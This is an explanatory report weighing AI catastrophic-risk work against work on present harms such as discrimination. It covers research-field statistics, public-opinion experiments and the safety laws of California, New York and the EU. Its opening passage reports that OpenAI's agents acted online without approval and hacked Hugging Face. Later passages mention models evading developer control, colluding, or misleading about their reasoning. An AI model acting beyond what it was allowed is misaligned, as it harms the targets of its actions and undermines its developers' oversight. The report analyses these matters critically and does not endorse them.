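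The argument intensified again in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had acted online without approval. Groups of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down when safeguards can't keep pace. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own. He now thought that an extra year or two could substantially reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him.

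Two critics raised different objections, neither of which requires believing that catastrophe is a distraction. Sara Hooker, a co-founder of Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that she worries about misinformation and about who gets access to AI. She also said that a slowdown would let a few large companies dictate the pace for everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company currently winning.

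MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports Gebru's view that biased algorithms and misinformation hurt people now, and that concern about future catastrophes draws attention away from these harms. In a later CNN interview, described in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she made the same complaint about talk of national security and rivalry between countries.

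Some people on the safety side thought Amodei had asked for too little. After he published a second essay on 30 November, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

### Why catastrophe might come first

Few people spell out the whole argument for giving catastrophe priority. It needs four premises:

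1. AI has a real chance of killing a vast number of people.
2. Deaths add up, so a 1% chance of a million deaths matters as much as 10,000 certain ones.
3. More work can lower the chance of catastrophe by enough to matter.
4. That work competes with work on present harm for the same resources.

By the standard formula for risk, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. The slow harm imagined earlier kills 2,000 people a year for 25 years, or 50,000 in all. Catastrophe therefore ranks higher if its probability is above one in 160,000.

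Supporters of work on catastrophic risk can cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. If each of those outcomes killed everyone, that would mean 400 million expected deaths. But these are opinions about an event that has never happened, and other researchers, including Hooker, don't find the danger credible.

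El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines the usual argument for extinction as three steps: machines start to improve themselves rapidly, they become superintelligent, and their aims turn out to be lethal to people. Suppose that each step has a 20% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The probability of all three is then 0.8%, which gives 64 million expected deaths. A sceptic who gives each step a 1% chance gets one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce enormous disagreement about priorities. The true risk could also be higher, because people could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe without any of these steps happening.

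A low probability isn't by itself a reason to ignore a danger. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses the *Nature* editorial and how likely a catastrophe has to be before it deserves attention. Its title suggests that a large enough catastrophe deserves attention even if it is unlikely. But a danger can deserve serious study without deserving the most money.

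Adding up deaths raises problems. Some people also count future generations, whom an extinction would prevent from existing. With a trillion future lives in the sum, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means a loss of a million expected lives, so someone can reject the high probability of extinction and still give preventing it the same priority. Many people distrust this reasoning because it lets any sufficiently large imagined disaster outrank every real one. Most discrimination also doesn't kill anyone, so comparing a refused loan with a risk of death requires deciding how much weight to give each, much like the court's choice of how many detentions are as bad as one violent crime.

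Adding up expected lives saved also leaves out responsibility. A hospital whose software refers too few Black patients is wronging those patients and owes them a remedy, even if its money would save more expected lives in a laboratory studying rogue AI. A charity that has wronged nobody is freer to spend its budget wherever it expects to do the most good. The priority argument is therefore much more persuasive as advice to a charity than to the hospital.

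The third premise gets less discussion than the first but matters as much, because a donor can only pay to reduce the risk. If $100 million spent on present harms would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths, spending it on catastrophe is better only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in eight million. That looks easy to someone who puts the risk at 1%, since it means removing only one part in 80,000 of that risk, but nobody can measure so small a change. Some of the money might even raise the risk, for instance by helping a company build a more powerful model sooner.

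### The distraction argument

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the argument that a focus on unlikely disasters diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised communities. On this view, the result is "deferred justice", where equality has to wait until speculative risks are dealt with. The argument holds only if resources are limited, concern about catastrophe takes them from work on present harm, and present harm deserves them more.

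The first premise is true but weak. A foundation with a fixed budget can fund AI safety with money taken from something unrelated to AI. Alarm about AI could also increase the total attention to AI's harms, if people who start by reading about extinction go on to read about biased hiring software.

The second premise compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose funders spend $60 million a year on present harms. Alarm about catastrophe then brings in $100 million for safety research, and spending on present harms rises to $80 million. This rise doesn't show that the alarm drew no money away from present harms, because published budgets don't record what funders would have spent without it. If spending on present harms would have reached $120 million without the alarm, the alarm reduced it by $40 million; if it would have stayed at $60 million, the alarm increased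 it by $20 million.

The third premise depends on how likely catastrophe is, which is disputed. If attention is limited, an hour a legislator spends on biased software is also an hour not spent on catastrophe, but only people who think catastrophe matters more would call that a distraction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will see safety research as a diversion, while someone who puts it at 5% will think that of much other work. Evidence of displacement could show that one cause draws effort away from the other, but not which should have priority.

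Some critics add that companies encourage fear of catastrophe because they profit from it. In MDZ's account, Gebru says that OpenAI uses mathematical advances to impress the public and spread a false story about superintelligence, which attracts investors. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for restraint. These are good reasons to check the companies' claims and let others set the rules, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger. A company could exaggerate a real danger, and some warnings come from people who criticize the companies. Jacob Coxon, whose warnings helped to start the September debate, resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives.

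The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to call all of safety research speculative, because part of what safety researchers study is now a present harm. The attack was far less severe than extinction, but it had a real victim and involved AI agents acting without their developers' approval.

### What alarming headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

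In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

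The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The adjusted P-value is the probability of getting an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
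| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

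The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. Only one of the seven effects on ratings of immediate harm was negative, though all should have been if the headlines had distracted people from it. That one came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't repeat the result. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 points there is unlikely.

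The two experiments differed, though. In the second, each participant rated one statement of each kind. In the third, everyone rated all the statements, so even the control group read about existential risks during the survey. This may have made the groups more alike and hidden a small effect.

In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Many ratings may have been close to the top of the scale, or people may not compare disasters by adding up the lives at stake, even though they should under the priority argument.

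These experiments are good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but they don't measure the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as very worrying, whereas policymakers with limited time have to choose among them. Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not funding or law. A foundation could move its entire budget from fairness to catastrophe while the public remained just as worried about fairness. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

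### Three ways to count research

Published papers are a better guide to where researchers put their effort. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| | All papers | Ethics | Safety | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 318 (4.6%) | 34 (0.5%) | 94.9% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,213 (6.0%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 87.6% |

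Safety research grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. Ethics research stayed at about 5% to 7% of papers throughout. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and the safety figure barely changed as the field grew.

Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences for keywords and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified 2,874 papers with only safety keywords as pure safety and 2,959 with only ethics keywords as pure ethics. Only 609 papers had both. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field.

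The 83.1% figure may overstate the separation. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, so collaborations between pure specialists can hardly make up 83.1% of the total unless the calculation leaves out most mixed authors. But an author with ten safety papers counts as mixed if just one of them contains a single ethics keyword.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety and ethics specialists, and they conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this dependence comes from how co-authorship works in general, where a few prolific people have many co-authors. A better sign of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were connected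 within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the themes of 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 organisations and various individuals. The most common concern in the ethics papers was discrimination, exclusion and toxicity. In the safety papers it was badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, unequal environmental damage or the lack of a way to challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers were almost alone in studying AI systems that improve themselves, collude with each other or give misleading accounts of their reasoning.

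### How definitions shape the counts

The three studies define safety research differently. Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition, while Roytburg and Miller also include technical work on making ordinary models reliable. These two studies had 4,317 papers in common. The table shows where Silva and Oduro's first round of classification put the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics or safety.

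| Roytburg and Miller's label | Silva and Oduro: ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

The studies largely agree on which papers count as ethics research, but Silva and Oduro count barely a quarter of the other team's safety papers as safety research. This difference affects how the field appears to have grown, since a count that included reliability research would probably start much higher in 2020 and show slower growth.

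Silva and Oduro acknowledge that race is absent from safety research partly because the narrow definition of safety counts most work on social bias as ethics. To get around this, they rely on three other measures: how often safety papers mention race at all, which words authors use for racial harm, and where papers about race appear.

The problem still partly affects the first of these, because a paper about racist chatbots will usually have been classified as ethics before anyone counts how many safety papers mention race. None of the 91 safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness had race as a central or substantial topic, which is more telling because that category's definition explicitly includes biased outputs.

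The vocabulary measure is more independent, because the model recorded vocabulary separately from the paper's field. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The measure of where papers were published doesn't depend on the boundary between safety and ethics either. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers about race but only 2.5% of all papers. So the separation between safety research and research on race is real, even if its exact size depends on the definitions.

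### Has safety research displaced ethics research?

As safety research grew, ethics papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0% of conference papers, and their number nearly quadrupled. Their share should have fallen if safety research had pushed them out. The rest of machine learning lost share instead. Research on race also grew, from 17 ethics papers in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and remained at 5% to 7% of ethics research every year.

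Silva and Oduro's best hint that safety work is displacing ethics work comes from the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, which publish 97% of safety papers. The share of papers on ethics at these conferences fell to 4.2% in 2025. But the published percentages imply that it averaged only about 3% from 2020 to 2022, so the fall followed a rise, and a single fall could easily have some other cause.

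Ethics research might still have grown faster without competition from safety research. Safety's share of papers rose by 5.9 percentage points, and nobody knows how many of those papers would otherwise have been about ethics. The counts are consistent with anything from none to all of them. If all of them would have been, ethics would have reached about 12% of papers in 2025.

This growth in safety research also probably doesn't reflect concern about catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, too few to have crowded out much other work. Most of the growth may have followed the popularity of chatbots, which gave researchers of every kind something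 new to study. However, conference papers leave out much of what safety organisations publish on their own websites, so the true number of studies of catastrophe is certainly higher.

The separation that Roytburg and Miller found is consistent with either side's view. If the fields employ different people, a new safety project may take nobody away from ethics, but the fields can still compete for students and grants. A more direct test would follow people who published on ethics in 2020 and count how many had switched to safety by 2025, which a map of co-authors doesn't show.

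Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, over time, safety papers have shifted towards ethics papers more than the other way round. This may mean that safety researchers are taking more interest in present harms. It may also mean that ethics researchers have moved to safety organisations and taken their interests with them, which is closer to what the distraction argument predicts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer another explanation, that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

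### Money and political time

The limited evidence on funding doesn't show a collapse in support for work on present harm. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations often decide on grants months ahead, so some of this money may reflect priorities set before the statement.

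TPR explains that effective altruists, who provide much of the funding for safety research, originally focused on global poverty and later turned towards existential risks. If they hadn't become worried about AI, many of their donations might have gone to global health or pandemic prevention rather than fairness research. In that case, the people who lost out were poor people or possible victims of a pandemic, whom neither side of this dispute usually mentions.

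Concern about catastrophe more plausibly displaces attention to present harm in politics than in research, because political time is harder to expand than a research budget. The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with harms to society, including threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and each country's own laws were better suited to problems such as bias. This division of work is reasonable if those processes and laws actually deal with bias, but otherwise it does nothing for a person whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down for a job.

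## Which harms do laws and company policies count as safety harms?

The organisers of the British summit left bias to existing processes and national laws. Since then, California and New York have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, and the European Commission has published a code of practice for them. Developers have also written frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that require particular safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities. Most of these documents define a safety harm as something close to a disaster. Discrimination mostly comes under other rules, some of which don't apply yet.

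### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York amended its own law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

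Both laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk" and define it in almost the same words. The full texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

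- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators in both states had first considered a higher threshold. New York's was originally 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

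Lowering the threshold would not bring in discrimination, because discrimination isn't on the list of conduct. Suppose hospitals use a frontier model that refers too few Black patients for treatment, and 60 of them die as a result. These deaths don't count towards a catastrophe, because the model has not helped to build a weapon, committed anything like murder or escaped anyone's control. An attack like the one on Hugging Face is on the list, but it would have to do far more damage than most cyberattacks do to count as a catastrophe.

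Developers must report some smaller incidents too. If people lose control of a frontier model and it injures one person, California gives the developer 15 days to tell the authorities, and New York will give 72 hours. A single injury caused by loss of control can therefore count as a safety harm, even though 60 deaths may not if the model was working as its users intended.

These definitions mainly determine what developers must disclose. Neither law bans the release of a dangerous model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also list the languages a model supports, but they don't have to show that its safeguards work equally well in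 each. A developer could list Hausa and comply even if the model were much less safe in Hausa than in English.

### A million small harms

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about their medicines, and slightly wrong answers raise each person's chance of dying that year by one in 10,000. One should expect 100 deaths, twice the number in the two laws. But each death is a separate event. If $h_j$ is the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident $j$, the total harm is

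$$H = \sum_j h_j$$

whereas the laws' casualty test is whether

$$\max_j h_j > 50$$

Here the total is 100 and the largest incident is one, so the chatbot falls far below the threshold.

The chatbot would also fail the conduct test, so a different example is needed to show the effect of the words "single incident". Suppose AI agents acting without supervision trick a million people out of $1,500 each, a loss of $1.5 billion. Theft by false pretence is on the list. If the agents worked together in one campaign, a court would probably treat the thefts as a single incident, and the loss would exceed the threshold. If thousands of unconnected agents each tricked a few hundred people, the total loss would be the same, but the largest incident might involve less than $1 million.

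Neither law defines "incident", so a lawyer could argue that all the harms caused by one fault in a model are a single incident. That argument might work for the medical chatbot's errors, but not for discrimination in lending. If a biased model cost a million people $2,000 each by wrongly refusing them loans, the total would be $2 billion. Even if a court called this one incident, refusing a loan is not theft, and a loan never received is hard to describe as lost property.

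There is a good reason to look at single incidents: a threshold based on yearly totals would catch nearly every popular product, including very safe ones. A model with 500 million users would contribute to 100 serious injuries a year even if the risk to each user were only one in five million. A limit on the risk to each user would avoid this problem, because it could separate the popular model from the medical chatbot, which is 500 times as dangerous per person. Regulators could apply such a limit to each group separately, which would also show whether one group bears most of the risk.

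### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers can meet those duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains its safety rules, which the lead drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow.

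Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, the company must set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and decide in advance what level is acceptable. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

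Companies assess discrimination through a different procedure. The company must list other risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination and privacy. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale.

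The first condition gives companies a way to leave discrimination out. GPT-2 and Llama 2 treated groups unequally long before today's frontier models existed, so a company could argue that bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities. But a more capable model can also discriminate in new ways. It might infer applicants' religion from their writing and act on it in thousands of companies at once. The Code gives some support for counting such discrimination, because it lists "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Whether companies can exclude it will depend on how strictly the Commission's AI Office reviews their reasoning.

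The first draft included large-scale discrimination among six systemic risks. The second moved it to a list of additional risks, and in the third, "additional" became "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Civil-society groups objected in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025), that the third draft made it voluntary to address risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images shared without consent.

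CDT also objected on legal grounds in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. It thought the drafters had left these risks out by reading the Act too narrowly, as requiring that advanced capabilities directly cause a systemic risk.

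According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters defended their choice by arguing that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products with it should answer for human rights violations. This is reasonable when a bank chooses to rank borrowers with a chatbot. It is less reasonable when the developer's own safety training makes a model refuse more questions about Muslims, because the bank can detect this problem but may be unable to fix it.

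The final Code is a compromise. Companies must consider fundamental rights, but only the four specified risks are certain to get a full assessment. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, thought the final text contained important provisions on fundamental rights, but also said that developers had won important concessions. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, calls the Code a significant step but criticises the closed-door talks with industry during drafting.

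Discrimination has a firmer place in the reporting rules. If a signatory's model leads to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, the company must report it within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is 10 days for a death. There is no minimum number of victims in either case. But an unfair refusal is much harder to notice than a death, and a company that decided discrimination wasn't a systemic risk has less reason to look for such refusals.

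### High-risk uses and banned images

The AI Act deals more directly with discrimination in its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public authorities and some businesses must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. These duties depend on the kind of decision being made, so they can protect a single job applicant.

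However, the European Union has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for hiring, credit and similar uses. They will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). The drafters of the Code wanted downstream businesses to take responsibility for human rights, but many of those businesses won't have the most relevant duties until more than two years after the Code's publication. General European laws on equality and data protection apply in the meantime.

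From 2 December 2026, the same reform bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A prosecutor won't need to show that the images are a systemic risk, depend on advanced capabilities or hurt more than 50 people. The third draft of the Code had made these images an optional harm, so the law can give people stronger protection against a harm that a safety code treats as optional. But the ban came only after many people had been harmed. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created large numbers of sexualised images of real women.

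### Discrimination in company frameworks

American law influences the frameworks that companies write, since catastrophic risk is the only risk that SB 53 requires large developers to cover. Silva and Oduro found that these frameworks commonly focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold that would trigger safeguards if a model performed worse for one racial group, spread stereotypes or put Black people at a disadvantage in housing, employment or criminal justice.

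Two company frameworks, both from 2025, are exceptions because they cover discrimination. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and an independent AI ethics committee must review serious enough cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Cohere sells models mainly to businesses, which might use them to sort job applications, so discrimination is a risk to Cohere's business as well as to the applicants.

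OpenAI's framework shows how a company can exclude discrimination without mentioning it. In the April 2025 version, the company closely tracks a danger only if that danger meets five criteria. The second column of the table applies these criteria to a hypothetical hiring model that ranks women too low.

| OpenAI's criterion | Would the biased hiring model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, by comparing equally qualified men and women |
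| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if a large part of the economy used it |
| New: not already possible with older tools | Probably not, because older hiring software also discriminates |
| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Partly, since an employer can fix the model but can't easily give back lost years of a career |

The fourth criterion makes sense if the aim is to catch dangers nobody has prepared for. It also makes a harm less likely to qualify if people have suffered it for a long time.

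Another difficulty is that most triggers concern what a model can do, while bias concerns what it tends to do. A company can expect more capable models to be better at designing weapons, and can prepare stronger safeguards for each level of capability. But bias may grow, shrink or change direction from one model to the next.

A company could still write a trigger for unequal refusals, such as holding back any chatbot that refuses harmless requests about one group more than twice as often as requests about another. The middle-sized version of Llama 2 would have failed this test on Muslim versus White names. The largest version would have passed, although it refused more often than the middle-sized one for both. The company would also need a maximum refusal rate for every group, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing more requests about the better-treated group.

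### Governments narrow the meaning of safety

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new remit therefore extended beyond catastrophes to crimes that usually hurt one person at a time, but it left out discrimination, which also often hurts people individually.

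The change in the United States went further. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights as well as national security. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose remit emphasised risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also had to assess foreign AI systems.

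In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order criticizes models that distort facts for the sake of diversity, such as image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the ideology it opposes.

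American policy therefore still addressed bias, but the word had acquired another meaning. A fairness researcher might call a model biased if it associates Black people with crime, while an official who follows the order might call it biased if its developer has trained it to avoid that association in ways that distort the facts. The order covers only what the government buys, and developers can satisfy part of it by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions. But the government is a large customer, so a developer may hesitate to advertise its work on racial bias.

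The *International AI Safety Report* has changed in a similar direction. The 2025 edition gave bias its own section among the ways AI systems malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control. The 2026 edition kept the other two sections but had none on bias, because it narrowed its focus to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. That is a more scholarly reason than a government's dislike of the subject, but an official who relies on the newer edition for an overview of AI risks will still learn much less about discrimination.

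### Is a narrow definition better?

Supporters of narrow definitions of safety harm argue that a rule works only if people can tell when someone has broken it. Investigators can count deaths, but discrimination has several definitions, and a risk score can satisfy one while violating another. A company required to prevent every kind of unfairness might therefore always be violating at least one definition.

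This is a good reason to choose a definition, but not to leave discrimination out. In 1978, American regulators adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants falls below that threshold, because 20 is two-thirds of 30. The rule is crude, but it is clearer than "evading the control" of a developer, which SB 53 includes without explaining.

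Another argument is that a narrow safety law is more likely to survive a change of government. The British institute survived after it stopped working on bias, and politicians who disagree about racism can agree that chatbots shouldn't help people make nerve agents. But a narrow scope doesn't guarantee survival. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, although it also covered only very large harms, and a year later signed SB 53, which imposed lighter duties. Wiley notes that even the amended RAISE Act is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law instead of separate state rules. If leaving out discrimination does win political support, it does so by leaving some people without protection.

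The most important argument for leaving discrimination out of AI safety laws is that other laws already forbid it. New York's RAISE Act keeps those laws in force by stating that its duties are additional to any others. A specialised safety agency could then concentrate on catastrophes while civil rights agencies dealt with bias. Whether this works depends on how strong the other laws are.

### How well do other laws cover discrimination?

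American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral rule that hurts one group more without a good enough justification. Biased software usually causes the second kind, because its developers rarely instruct it to reject anyone by race. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcement against disparate impact a low priority. Congress has written the ban on disparate impact into employment law, so workers can still sue, but they are less likely to get help from the government.

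Derek Mobley is using a private lawsuit to challenge hiring software sold by the company Workday. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. The court has not yet found that the software discriminates. People can bring such a case only if they suspect that a program was involved, and most rejected applicants never find out whether one was.

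Some states have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring since October 2025. These rules apply even when there has been no disaster, so they are the best evidence for leaving discrimination out of safety laws.

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, after technology companies objected, legislators postponed it until 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, which left it without effect for its first two years. In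 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's and claiming that it might force models to give false results.

Even a strong version of Colorado's law would leave gaps. Anti-discrimination laws mainly cover decisions such as whom to hire, lend to or house, so they deal best with allocative harm. They are much harder to apply to a chatbot that refuses more questions about Islam, writes worse answers in African American English or gives dangerous advice in Hausa. These are mostly representational and quality-of-service harms. The safety laws cover these harms only if they lead to a catastrophe of a kind they specify, so a Hausa speaker who receives dangerous advice may have no specific protection under either kind of law.

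## Can one assessment serve both fairness and safety?

Separate safety and fairness teams could both do their jobs properly and still miss the Hausa speaker who receives dangerous advice, just as two laws could both fail to cover her. The safety team might look for dangerous advice only in English, while the fairness team checks how well the chatbot writes Hausa. A joint assessment would look for dangerous advice in every language the chatbot supports. To design one, the fairness and safety communities, which often ignore each other, would have to agree on what to measure.

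### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people respond to the tension between AI ethics and AI safety.

| Mode | What people do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks replace arguments, and newcomers stay away |
| Disengagement | Avoid comparing the two agendas and "focus on the technical work" | Caricatures survive because nobody corrects them |
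| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences and divide the work, so that one side handles fairness and the other alignment | Nobody handles problems that belong to both |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements openly and work together on shared problems | Compromise may weaken the rules both sides wanted |

The organisers of the British summit chose coexistence when they left bias to other institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, and they recommend starting with shared problems instead of merging the communities or their moral outlooks. People can work on a problem together without first settling their other disagreements. For example, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 5% can both want a benchmark that measures what its makers say it measures.

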